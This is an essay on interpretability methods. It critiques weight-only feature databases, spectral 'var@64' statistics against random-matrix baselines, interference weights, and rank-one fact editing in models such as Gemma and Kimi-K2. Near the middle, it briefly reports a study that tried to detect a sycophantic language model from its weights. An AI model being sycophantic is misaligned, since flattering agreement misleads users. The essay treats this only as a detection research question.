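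A fixed list of directions may not be enough to describe attention, even if the directions are chosen with activation data. According to *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026), a few directions capture nearly all of the variation in attention within one text, but these directions differ from text to text.

### Variance isn't enough either

The output of a matrix only matters if later layers respond to it. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested how far variance alone can go by restricting GPT-2's residual stream, in blocks 3 to 8, to the directions along which it varies most:

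| Directions kept, of 768 | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Removing the last 0.1 percent of the variance raises perplexity from 47 to 145. In Mistral 7B, Salfati also compared the 128 directions of highest variance halfway through the model with the 128 that best predict the final block's output. They overlapped by 4 percent, while two random sets of this size would overlap by about 3 percent on the usual measure. Choosing directions by variance is therefore scarcely better than choosing them at random for finding the predictive ones.

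Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance equals its variance times its sensitivity, meaning how strongly the model's predictions react to a change in that direction. This doesn't fit his measurements. He found sensitivity to be about equal in all 768 directions, so the directions with the most variance should be the most important. Perhaps the small changes he used to measure sensitivity don't predict well the effect of removing hundreds of directions at once. The table still shows that, at least in GPT-2, a direction's share of the variance is a bad predictor of the damage from removing it.

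Salfati found another way that a component's role depends on its inputs. He replaced the last block of Mistral 7B with a single linear map that has 3 percent of the block's parameters, and perplexity rose by only 1.71. When he replaced five blocks one after another, it rose by 151. Each replacement slightly changed the inputs to the next block, so that block's replacement, which he had fitted to the block's normal inputs, became less accurate.

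### Different weights, same function

Two sets of weights can also differ in almost every entry and still compute exactly the same function. Any number in a feature database that differs between two such sets can't describe what the model does.

The order of the neurons is the simplest example. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over neurons, so moving a neuron's gate row, up row and down column together to another position doesn't change the output. When LARQL inserts a fact and names the new entry F8821@L26, the name only gives the entry's position in one file.

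The scale of a neuron's vectors is also partly arbitrary. If the up row is multiplied by 10 and the down column is divided by 10, the neuron behaves as before, but the singular vectors change. In an up matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the strongest read direction is (1, 0). After the second row is multiplied by 10, the strongest direction is (0, 1). This affects Mooring's statistics for Kimi-K2, which come from down matrices. It doesn't affect Divinci AI's gate vectors, because the Swish curve means that rescaling the neuron's other vectors can't compensate for a longer gate row.

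Training narrows this freedom in practice. Many developers penalise large weights, and among equivalent scalings of a neuron, the penalty is lowest when the up row and the down column have the same length. But compression can undo this balance. AWQ, a popular method for rounding weights to four bits, rescales channels before rounding, so databases built from two copies of one model may differ.

Inside an attention head, only products of matrices matter. For any invertible matrix A,

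```
(W_O A^(-1)) (A W_V) = W_O W_V
```

*AdaPTwin* (2024) calls such pairs "product twins" and shows that the query and key matrices of a basic transformer are another pair. Many newer models rotate queries and keys according to their position, which restricts the choice of A for that pair. Elhelo and Geva worked with the value-output product, and Franco and colleagues with the query-key product, so the choice of A doesn't affect their results, but it would affect a database of singular vectors of W_V alone.

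Normalisation causes more trouble for a gate search. A developer can multiply the learned normalisation factors, one per dimension, into the next matrix and then set them all to 1 without changing the model's output. Suppose the gate rows are (2, 0) and (0, 3) and the factors are 3 and 1. For the query (1, 1), the first neuron scores 2 and the second scores 3. Moving the factors into the matrix changes the rows to (6, 0) and (0, 3), so the first neuron scores 6 and the second still scores 3. The second ranking is the relevant one because the running model applies the factors before it computes the gate score.

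After moving the factors, a developer can also rotate the entire residual stream if the normalisation only divides by the stream's size and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated to match. Some compression tools do this.

| Change | What it alters in a database | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Neuron numbers | Gate scores, token lists |
| Rescaling up row and down column | Output token scores, singular vectors of up and down matrices | Gate scores |
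| Changing basis inside a head | Singular vectors of a single head matrix | SVD of the product |
| Moving normalisation factors | Gate scores, singular vectors of gate matrices | Down columns |
| Rotating the residual stream | Coordinates of every stored vector | Dot products within one file |

The last row matters for Divinci AI's DeepSeek and Kimi files because they contain no embeddings. A user has to take query vectors from another copy of the model, and those vectors are comparable with the files only if nobody has rotated that copy.

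### Interference weights

The misleading numbers discussed so far can change without changing the function the model computes. Interference weights are also misleading, but they are part of that function, even though they contribute nothing useful to it.

They come from superposition. Take the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and suppose a layer only has to pass each feature on unchanged. The dot products between the three directions give the effective connections from each feature to each other feature:

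```
[  1    -0.5  -0.5 ]
[ -0.5   1    -0.5 ]
[ -0.5  -0.5   1   ]
```

Only the 1s on the diagonal of this matrix are useful. The −0.5 entries are a by-product of fitting three features into two dimensions, though they could be misread as every feature suppressing the other two. If the next step sets negative values to zero, these entries only have an effect when features occur together. For example, two features at full strength each drop from 1 to 0.5. Whether the −0.5 entries matter therefore depends on how often features occur together, which isn't in the matrix.

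In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks of this type at Anthropic, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature present 2 percent of the time. They consider two definitions of an interference weight. One compares the weight with its ideal value in a larger network that doesn't have to squeeze its features together. The other removes the weight and measures whether the network's errors increase. Both definitions require data, the first to train the larger network and the second to measure the errors, so the weights alone don't determine which of them are interference.

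Training the network twice from different random starting points helped separate the two kinds of weight. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complex task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't separate them. Olah and colleagues call these results very preliminary and ask readers to treat them like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

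In 2026, their group found the same effect in a real language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Among other things, the researchers examined W_U W_E, a table with one score for every pair of tokens. With 4,096 tokens, the table has 16.8 million entries, but the two matrices multiplied to produce it contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each entry separately.

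For the token "IN", the largest entry in the table is "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the entry affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers then ranked the entries by how much they change the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. "utions" dropped far down the list, and sensible continuations in capital letters rose to the top, such as "T" and the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

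Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size. The researchers expanded the whole model into connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Deleting the 70 percent of connections with the least measured effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Large weights can still be informative. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were those for the first bytes of Chinese characters.

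A vindex has the same shortage of free parameters. One layer of Gemma 3 4B has 2.7 billion gate scores, one for each pair of a token and a neuron, but the embeddings and gate rows together contain only 0.7 billion numbers. So some high scores are probably by-products, and DESCRIBE cannot filter them out. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the same problem with transcoder features. They keep only connections that are statistical outliers, and still find that some of these don't hold up in context.

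The argument assumes that superposition is widespread, which not everyone accepts. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses a 2026 claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. That would make neuron databases more useful, but it wouldn't remove interference from the token table, which has many more tokens than dimensions.

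### What a feed-forward index leaves out

Even if every gate score were meaningful, an index of feed-forward neurons would lack attention. LARQL's own trace of "The capital of France is", from the README of Divinci AI's LARQL fork, shows how much that can matter. It lists what each layer adds to the score of "Paris" at the last position of the prompt:

| Layer | Attention | Feed-forward | Probability of "Paris" afterwards |
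|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | +22.2 | +34.4 | 0.002 |
| 23 | −16.9 | +55.9 | 0.024 |
| 24 | +105.7 | +24.4 | 0.714 |
| 25 | +4.3 | +94.4 | 0.997 |
| 26 | +83.1 | +18.7 | 0.999 |

The largest single contribution comes from attention, in the layer where "Paris" becomes the top prediction. Over all five layers, however, the feed-forward layers add more than attention (227.8 versus 198.4), so the neurons also contribute substantially.

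The probability of "Paris" is already 0.999 by layer 27, where DESCRIBE has its strongest entry for capital → Paris, so a user who relied on DESCRIBE to find the step that produces this answer would look in the wrong layer. The neuron behind that entry might still matter for other prompts, on which the model is less certain. LARQL also merges hits that share a target token, so its output may not show weaker entries for "Paris" from earlier layers.

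The trace doesn't prove that the fact is stored in attention, either. The model has to move information from "France" to the next and last word, "is". Neurons in earlier layers may have added something like "Paris" at the position of "France", which an attention head in layer 24 then copied. Or the head may have read "France" and produced "Paris" itself, as some of the heads that Elhelo and Geva studied do. The index contains the source of "Paris" only in the first case. To find out which happened, researchers would have to change the activations at "France" and see whether attention in layer 24 still adds 105.7.

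A token's score can also rise far more than its log-odds. In layer 24, "Paris" gains 130.1 points in total, but its log-odds rise by only about 4.6. In layer 26, it gains 101.8 points and its log-odds rise by 1.1. Presumably other tokens gain points too, and the final normalisation shrinks all the scores, so 105.7 measures the direct effect before these adjustments.

### Asking a language model to read weights

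If everything is in the weights, a capable enough reader might understand them without running the model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the MIT doctoral student Rikiya Takehi and his collaborators reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had worked out from the weights of a small network that the network played the video game Pong. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thought it likely that Astra could do this only because its training data included similar experiments by people.

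*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested a similar suspicion with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters on five datasets, then gave Claude every weight as text, rounded to three decimal places, without naming the dataset or classes. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the network. In some sessions Ahmed asked which dataset the network had been trained on, and in others what the images showed and what each output meant.

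| Training images | Network's accuracy | Claude's reading |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | 82–84% | Correct, with all ten classes in the right order |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | about 98% | Handwritten digits |
| Cats and dogs | about 88% | Correct once, with 35% confidence, and wrong once |
| Fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10, three times out of three |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | 99.6% | Animal photos, with no class right |

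When Ahmed asked Claude to name the dataset, it was right in three of nine sessions across the first four datasets. CIFAR-10 is a well-known dataset with a public label order. To test whether Claude was relying on this, Ahmed moved the four vehicle classes to different outputs and changed nothing else. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, but it still named the classes in the standard order. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong, including automobile and truck, which it took for deer and horse.

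Claude read some things from the weights accurately. It estimated from a running average that networks Ahmed had stopped after three training updates had received about three. The average starts at 1 and keeps 90 percent of its value at each update, which leaves about 0.73 after three. In the satellite network, Claude correctly found a green feature that favours output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it means trees. In one session it described the limit: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

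Most configurations had only one run. One forward pass through Ahmed's standard network takes about 2.9 million multiplications, and Claude could write at most 128,000 tokens per reply, so it couldn't have written out the calculation for even one image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a reader with a calculator could do. Kabra and colleagues' trained reader could simulate toy transformers with help from ordinary code. But a reader that computes the network's response to an input is running a forward pass, which weight-only analysis was supposed to avoid.

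According to Ahmed, in work by Takehi's group, Astra couldn't identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its users, but it could once it had access to the models' attention patterns.

Unlike Ahmed's classifiers, language models come with a tokenizer that gives the correct name of every output. Divinci AI read Gemma 4's weights with Qwen's token list instead, so its results have real scores under the wrong names, like those of Ahmed's reordered network. Even the right tokenizer doesn't give the relation between two tokens. A person who sees France → Paris thinks of "capital" without any help from the weights. To measure how much of a label comes from such prior knowledge, one could pair the input tokens of one neuron with the output tokens of another and ask the same labeller to name the relation. If the labeller finds a convincing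 relation nearly as often for these mismatched pairs as for the real ones, the labels are weak evidence about the neurons.

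## Spectral statistics and the random-matrix baseline

Labels need a baseline because a labeller may find a relation even between mismatched tokens. Singular values need one too, because even a random matrix has some directions that are stronger than others. A matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values in order of size. Researchers can compare the spectrum of a trained weight matrix with that of a random matrix to look for traces of training without running the model.

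A spectrum shows how a matrix spreads its strength over its directions, but not what those directions are. For example, the random rotations that Franco and colleagues used as a control for attention heads leave the spectrum unchanged. A spectrum therefore can't identify a feature, only show that a matrix differs from one filled with random numbers.

Divinci AI reports var@64, the share of a matrix's summed squared singular values held by the largest 64. A matrix with 2,048 equal singular values would have a var@64 of 64/2,048, or 0.031. A random matrix has a higher value, which depends on its shape.

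### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at least m, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/n. Let q = m/n. In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how the squared singular values λ of such a matrix spread out as it grows:

```
p(λ) = sqrt( (λ_max − λ)(λ − λ_min) ) / (2π q λ)

λ_min = (1 − √q)²        λ_max = (1 + √q)²
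```

All the values lie in the band between λ_min and λ_max, and their average is 1. The law holds for almost any distribution of the entries, so a matrix of random +1s and −1s gives the same band as one of normally distributed numbers, which matters for models with 1-bit weights.

To get var@64, find the cut-off above which a share 64/m of the values lie, then multiply that share by the average of the values above the cut-off. For the two largest models that Divinci AI has indexed, this gives:

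| | Kimi-K2 expert | DeepSeek-V4-Pro expert |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 7,168 × 2,048 | 7,168 × 3,072 |
| q | 0.286 | 0.429 |
| Band | 0.217 to 2.355 | 0.119 to 2.738 |
| Cut-off for the top 64 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| Average above the cut-off | 2.20 | 2.58 |
| Random var@64 | 64 × 2.20 / 2,048 = 0.069 | 64 × 2.58 / 3,072 = 0.054 |

Since q is at most 1, λ_max is at most 4, so the var@64 of a large random matrix is at most 4 × 64/m, or 0.0625 for a matrix with 4,096 columns.

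The law assumes that all entries have the same variance. In a trained matrix, some rows or columns may have much larger entries than others, which raises var@64 even if the signs are random. A stricter baseline would keep each entry's size and flip its sign at random. Products of matrices also need their own baseline. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* uses simulations to compare the query-key products of trained heads with products of random matrices.

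A spectrum that fits the random-matrix law doesn't prove that a matrix contains nothing learned, either. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) treats a weight matrix as a signal plus random noise and compares thresholds for separating the two. In this signal-plus-noise model, a single learned direction produces a singular value above the random band only if it is strong enough, and otherwise leaves no visible trace in the spectrum. For a matrix with the shape of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro expert, the direction's strength must be at least about half the largest random singular value.

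### Departures at both ends of the spectrum

Early random-matrix work supported keeping only the directions with the largest singular values. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that most singular values and vectors of trained networks still looked random, except for the largest singular values and their vectors. It concluded that learned information may be concentrated in these exceptions.

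The same research group then came to a different conclusion for transformers in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), which examined the language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a Marchenko-Pastur band to each weight matrix and looked for singular values outside it. Query matrices had many values above the band, while attention output matrices stayed close to it. In Pythia, a late block had more large values than an early one. Several types of matrix, including the feed-forward matrices of BERT and Pythia, also had values below the band.

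To test whether the outliers were related to the data, Staats and colleagues ran the models on text. For each matrix, they found the directions along which its inputs vary (the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix). They then recorded each right singular vector's highest similarity to any of these directions. In one of BERT's up matrices, the similarity exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped sharply inside the band. A random vector in BERT's 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.12. In the Llama block they examined most closely, the gate and up matrices also had singular values below the band whose vectors showed raised similarity.

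In Pythia, the largest singular directions lined up with the data within the first 1,000 training updates, and the smallest lined up much later. The smallest directions are therefore unlikely to be just left over from the random starting weights, although similarity to an input direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

Removal tests provide more direct evidence. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in all of Pythia's matrices of one type, and measured the perplexity. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every type. But in the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing some of the middle groups. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* likewise reports that values outside the random band affect perplexity far more than values inside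 it.

Small singular values can matter to a layer's output. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5. If training reduces one of them to 0.1, the layer may have learned to scale down an input that varies widely along that direction. The scaled-down signal can still make up much of the output, and setting the singular value to zero removes it. Staats and colleagues give a similar explanation and note that it applies mainly to matrices that aren't square. A random square matrix already has many singular values near zero, so a small one doesn't stand out.

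The smallest singular values mattered even more after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it on yes/no questions, its final accuracy was about the same as without the removal, but when they removed them after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. In the final version, they report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning. They say this explains why earlier researchers disagreed. Those who fine-tuned before removing small singular values found them essential, while those who didn't fine-tune found that removing them could help. They also warn that pruning a model after safety training could undo that training, but their experiment tested only question answering.

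Cancedda (2024) found that the directions with the smallest singular values in a model's embeddings also matter, because they produce attention sinks, which are tokens that many positions attend to. Removing sizeable parts of the embedding spectrum did little harm to predictions as long as the sinks still worked.

### What a list of the top 64 directions leaves out

Divinci AI's DeepSeek-V4-Pro file has 64 directions per expert, too few to cover the group of largest values in the removal test, which would have 307 directions for this shape. The file contains nothing from the low end, where Staats and colleagues found signs of learning in Llama's gate matrices.

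The fixed number can also be too high. If only ten of an expert's singular values lie above the random band, the other 54 stored vectors come from the part of the spectrum where vectors look mostly random. Divinci AI leaves out the singular values, so a user can't tell where the band ends. Storing the directions whose singular values lie above or below the band, along with those values, would be better.

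An index of the smallest singular values would need high-precision weights. *Small Singular Values can Increase in Lower Precision* notes that small perturbations such as rounding tend to increase small singular values but hardly change large ones. Rounding a matrix to four bits may therefore remove some of the unusually small values that Staats and colleagues found informative.

Even directions that look random may be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5 percent accuracy and the frozen one 46 percent. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80 percent of the total was gone. The normal network still reached 50 percent, but the frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned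 to work with the exact random weights in the frozen layers.

### Divinci AI's claim that structure dissolves

Divinci AI's *When the Circuit Dissolves*, by Mike Mooring, uses var@64 to support a much broader conclusion. It suggests that low-precision training dissolves the structure that interpretability tools rely on. The paper claims that the top 64 directions hold about 85 percent of the summed squares in transformers with 16-bit weights, while the spectra of two models with 1-bit weights, Bonsai 8B and Microsoft's BitNet, can't be told apart from random ones. Both 1-bit models still answer questions correctly.

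On 25 April 2026, he extended the claim to three mixture-of-experts models with weights in the eight-bit format fp8 or the four-bit format MXFP4. He compares all of these models with a random baseline of 0.09, which he says follows from the Marchenko-Pastur law for "a 128-column gate-proj matrix". But a matrix with 128 columns has at most 128 nonzero singular values. The largest 64 hold at least half of the total, so its var@64 can't be below 0.5. Also, none of the models has a gate matrix of this shape.

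With the baseline for each model's own shape, the comparison changes:

| Model | Shape | Reported var@64 | Random var@64 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6,144 or 12,288 × 1,536 | 0.85 | 0.087 or 0.072 | 10 to 12 |
| Bonsai 8B | 12,288 × 4,096 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 2.5 |
| BitNet | 6,912 × 2,560 | 0.111 | 0.061 | 1.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 7,168 × 2,048 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 × 2,048 | 0.108 | 0.084 | 1.3 |
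| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 × 3,072 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 1.2 |

The number of neurons is an assumption for Bonsai, BitNet and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the conclusion for Bonsai doesn't depend on it. Bonsai uses the Qwen3 architecture, and in Divinci AI's *The Two Models That Never Met. Both Measured at the Same Depth*, Mooring gives the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 a width of 4,096. A random matrix of that width can't exceed 0.0625 if the layer has at least as many neurons as dimensions, as feed-forward layers normally do. Bonsai's reported 0.093 is well above that.

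All six values are above the random baseline. Var@64 varies so little between random matrices of this size that chance can't explain even the smallest gap. Rows or columns of unequal size might explain some of the excess, and the sign-flipping control could test this. But var@64 alone can't show how many learned directions there are. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the whole excess could come from one direction nearly four times as strong as the largest random singular value, or from many directions that are each slightly stronger than random.

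Comparing raw values across matrix shapes causes other errors. On its organisation page, Divinci AI orders the three mixture-of-experts models by var@64 and concludes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low value that its experts are the most "shared/redundant". But random matrices of the same three shapes have the same order. In *Kimi-K2-Instruct Vindex*, Mooring classifies a model as dissolved if its var@64 is below 0.15. A random 2,048 × 768 matrix has a var@64 of about 0.19, so it would count as structured under this rule.

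The same card describes Kimi-K2's first layer as flat because its var@64 is only 0.037. That layer isn't divided into experts, so its matrices have up to 7,168 singular values, and a random matrix of this width would have a var@64 of at most 0.036. Mooring calls the layer's largest singular values, 10.7, 8.6 and 8.1, nearly uniform, but the top values of a random matrix of this size would differ by less than 1 percent. These numbers are therefore evidence of learned structure, although Mooring uses the layer as an example of one without it.

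### The 85 percent figure

A var@64 of 0.85 would be far above random for any of these shapes, so the contrast between 16-bit and low-precision models depends on whether this figure is right. Staats and colleagues published spectra that include Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models for which Mooring reports roughly 85 percent, so the figure can be checked against them.

If 64 of the 4,096 singular directions in a Llama down matrix held 85 percent of the sum of squared singular values, the squared singular values of the other 4,032 would average 0.15 on a scale where the overall average is 1. Llama's feed-forward layers have 14,336 neurons, which gives the same q as a Kimi-K2 expert, so the random band starts at 0.217. More than a quarter of all the values would therefore lie below the band. Staats and colleagues fitted the band to the actual variance of the matrix in block 10 and report no values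 below it.

This check is indirect and covers only one layer, but it contradicts the claim for that layer. Yu and Wu's finding that transformer weight matrices have many directions of similar strength is also hard to reconcile with the 85 percent figure. The figure may come from mistakenly computing only the few hundred largest singular values and dividing by their sum instead of the sum of all of them. This would be easy to check, because a full SVD of one Llama down matrix takes minutes at most on an ordinary computer.

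The figures may also describe different matrices. Mooring introduces the 85 percent figure as a property of down matrices, but his 25 April table lists Gemma's 0.85 under gate matrices, alongside gate values for the mixture-of-experts models. The Kimi-K2 card from two days earlier used down matrices.

### Precision and other differences between the models

Even if all the reported values were correct, they wouldn't show that low precision flattens a spectrum. The fp8 and MXFP4 models in the comparison are mixture-of-experts models, while Gemma, Llama and the other 16-bit models with a reported value are dense, with one large feed-forward network per layer. A 16-bit mixture-of-experts model would help separate the effect of precision from that of architecture. Divinci AI has published a vindex of one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but lists no var@64 for it.

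GPT-OSS 120B doesn't fit the claim that everything below 16 bits dissolves. Its expert weights, which make up more than 90 percent of its parameters, are natively in MXFP4, according to SemiAnalysis. Mooring nevertheless counts it among the structured 16-bit models. His evidence, in Divinci AI's *The Architecture Every Language Model Converges To* (2026), is that its largest singular value grows from 111 in the first layer to 13,056 in the last. This shows that the later matrices have a much stronger top direction, but it doesn't show how any one layer spreads its strength over the other directions. He doesn't report the model's var@64.

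Mooring's explanation has also shifted. In the Kimi-K2 card, he argues that training precision is what matters, because rounding a finished 16-bit model should preserve its spectrum. But in the same table he lists Bonsai as a 16-bit model that its developers later reduced to 1 bit, and classifies it as dissolved. In *When the Circuit Dissolves*, he describes Bonsai both as natively trained in 1 bit and as derived from a higher-precision model. If it started as an ordinary 16-bit model, it is a counterexample to the card's argument.

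Mooring's account of fp8 also has a problem. Kimi-K2's weights are stored in blocks of 128 by 128 numbers, and each block has its own scale factor. Mooring writes that these factors don't affect the relative strength of the singular directions, but that is true only if all the factors are equal. For example, if a matrix has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, multiplying the second entry by 3 raises the top direction's share of the summed squares from 50 to 90 percent. By Mooring's figures, Kimi-K2's factors vary by about 41 percent around their mean. He also reports checking the rescaled weights, so the program may have applied the factors correctly, but if it skipped them, it measured a matrix that the model doesn't use.

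### The "universal constants"

The dissolution claim is part of Mooring's larger search for numbers that all transformers share. On its Gemma 4 card, Divinci AI lists five universal constants, including the share of active neurons and a measure of gate coherence. In *The Architecture Every Language Model Converges To*, Mooring no longer treats these two as constants, because the share of active neurons ranges from 6 to 39 percent and gate coherence from 0.53 to 0.81. He claims that three other properties hold within 15 percent across models: a four-stage circuit, the 85 percent spectrum and a "layer temperature" called C4.

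C4 is the variance of the product of a neuron's gate and up activations, averaged over neurons. Measuring it requires running the model. The values for Divinci AI's main group of models are 0.042, 0.041, 0.036 and 0.012. Their standard deviation is about 40 percent of their mean, not 15 percent, and the largest is 3.5 times the smallest. Two Qwen3 models have values of 0.411 and 0.804, and MedGemma has 1.898. Mooring acknowledges that C4 is at best a constant for models outside the Qwen3 family, and treats MedGemma's value as a probable measurement problem.

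Values for the same model also differ between sources. Ministral-3B has a C4 of 0.036 in that post and 0.265 on the organisation page. A run with three random seeds gave 0.0407 ± 0.0004 for Gemma 4 E2B, which Divinci AI presents as evidence of a constant reproducible to 1 percent. This result shows that the measurement is repeatable for one model, but not that other models have the same value.

A more basic reason to doubt that C4 is a universal constant is that it depends on the arbitrary scale of the up rows, as the singular vectors of an up matrix do. Making every up row 10 times as long, and shrinking the down columns to compensate, multiplies C4 by 100.

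In the Kimi-K2 card, Mooring uses the name C4 for var@64 instead. The card gives an expected C4 of 0.80 to 0.90 for 16-bit models, but its comparison table lists Gemma's var@64 as 0.041, which is actually Gemma's activation variance. That value would make Gemma dissolved under the card's own rule, yet the table calls it non-dissolved. The single C4 column on the organisation page lists activation variance for some models and var@64 for others, so sorting it compares two unrelated quantities.

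A similar confusion affects C2, the total probability that a model gives to its eight most likely next tokens. Mooring lists 99.7 percent for Kimi-K2, marked as inferred from the model's configuration, which routes each token to eight experts. The number of experts gives no information about how probability is spread over next tokens.

### Predictions and corrections

Mooring has acknowledged some of the weaknesses. In the update of 25 April, he wrote that he had expected all three mixture-of-experts models to have a var@64 between 0.80 and 0.90, and that he was wrong. But two days earlier, the Kimi-K2 card had already reported a low value for that model and predicted a var@64 below 0.15 for any model trained in fp8 or lower precision, so it's unclear what he had predicted. The card also describes the dissolution claim as a hypothesis based on three very different models, not a causal proof.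 In *When the Circuit Dissolves*, he considers the possibility that the 1-bit models have the same structure as the others in a form that an SVD can't detect.

Mooring has not corrected the baseline in his later posts. *The Two Models That Never Met* repeats the claim that the spectra of 1-bit models are nearly random and cites the earlier post for the measurements. In April, he announced that a preprint on the constants would appear that week. A later copy of Divinci AI's organisation page still lists the preprint as forthcoming and repeats the claim that three properties hold within 15 percent.

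## Whether editing a database entry shows what it does

A spectrum describes a whole matrix, so it can't show what a single entry does. A more direct test is to change one entry and see whether the model's answers change. The reasoning behind many published edits is that if changing an entry changes the model's answer about a fact, the entry must have stored that fact.

A successful insertion doesn't show that the edited entry held the original fact. Suppose the early layers have raised the score of "Paris" to 10 and every other token is at 0. If someone then rewrites an idle neuron in a late layer so that it adds 15 to "Rome", the model will answer "Rome", even though the neuron had nothing to do with the old answer and whatever produced "Paris" is still in place.

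Deleting an entry gives better evidence of what it does. If switching off a neuron lowers the score of "Paris", the neuron was contributing to that score. But it may be one of hundreds that contribute, or it may do something every answer depends on.

### Rank-one edits

Most of these edits add a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix:

```
W_new = W + a b^T        so        W_new x = W x + (b · x) a
```

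The edited layer adds a multiple of the vector a to its original output, where the multiple is proportional to the input's dot product with b. An input orthogonal to b therefore gives the same output as before.

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It edits a down matrix. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME needs the neuron activations k at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and an output v that makes the model say "Rome". It averages k over several dozen texts and finds v by gradient descent. The edit is then

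```
W_new = W + (v − W k) (C^(-1) k)^T / (k^T C^(-1) k)
```

where C describes how the neurons' activations vary together on ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For a different input k', the output changes by the same vector (v − W k), multiplied by

```
(k^T C^(-1) k') / (k^T C^(-1) k)
```

A subject whose activations resemble those of the Eiffel Tower therefore moves part of the way to Rome too.

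ROME runs the model to get both k and v, so it isn't a weight-only method. Its formula adds some multiple of (v − W k) to nearly every down column in the layer instead of editing a single database entry, so a successful edit doesn't single out any one neuron.

### Deleting "Paris"

Divinci AI's *Deleting Paris from a Language Model* claims that a rank-one edit to one gate matrix in Gemma 4 E2B "completely suppresses a learned fact". The target is feature 11179 in layer 27. It ranked first in a search for "Paris", with a score of 18.10, while the next feature scored 4.21. If v is the feature's gate row, scaled to length 1, the edit at full strength is

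```
W_new = W − (W v) v^T
```

(Divinci AI writes the factors in a different order, which doesn't fit the shape of the matrix.) The edit removes from every gate row its component along v. Take the two-neuron layer from earlier sections and delete the first neuron, so that v = (1, 0):

```
[ 3  0 ]          [ 0  0 ]
[ 4  5 ]   →      [ 0  5 ]
```

The edit erases all of the target row and part of the other neuron's row. In a model with 1,536 dimensions, two gate rows usually overlap much less than these two, so the damage to other neurons should be small.

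Before the edit, Divinci AI lists the result for "The capital of France is" as "Paris", with a gate score of 18.10. After the edit, it lists the result as "ABSENT from top-25 features". This second result describes the index, not the model's answer. A row of zeros has a gate score of zero for every query, so after the edit feature 11179 can't be in the top 25 as long as 25 other neurons have positive scores. Deleting a neuron unrelated to Paris would keep that neuron out of the top 25 just as reliably.

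The edit could still be a useful experiment. Gemma's activation function returns zero for a gate score of zero, so the edit switches the neuron off in the running model. The published instructions end with the right measurement, loading the edited model and generating five tokens after "The capital of France is", but Divinci AI doesn't report the output. Repeating the experiment would require the original weights, because the files listed for the Gemma 4 vindex aren't enough to run a model.

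The feature's top tokens give reason to doubt that the answer changed. They are "capital", "capitale", "Hauptstadt" and "Seoul". If the labels are right, the neuron responds to "Paris" and promotes "capital", which would help the model continue a text like "Paris is the". The test prompt instead requires a component that responds to "France" or "capital" and promotes "Paris".

The post also describes its features as the top 64 singular vectors of each layer's down matrix and argues that such directions can be edited without affecting others. But a down matrix in this model has at most 1,536 singular vectors, so number 11179 has to be a neuron, and arguments based on the orthogonality of singular vectors don't apply to it.

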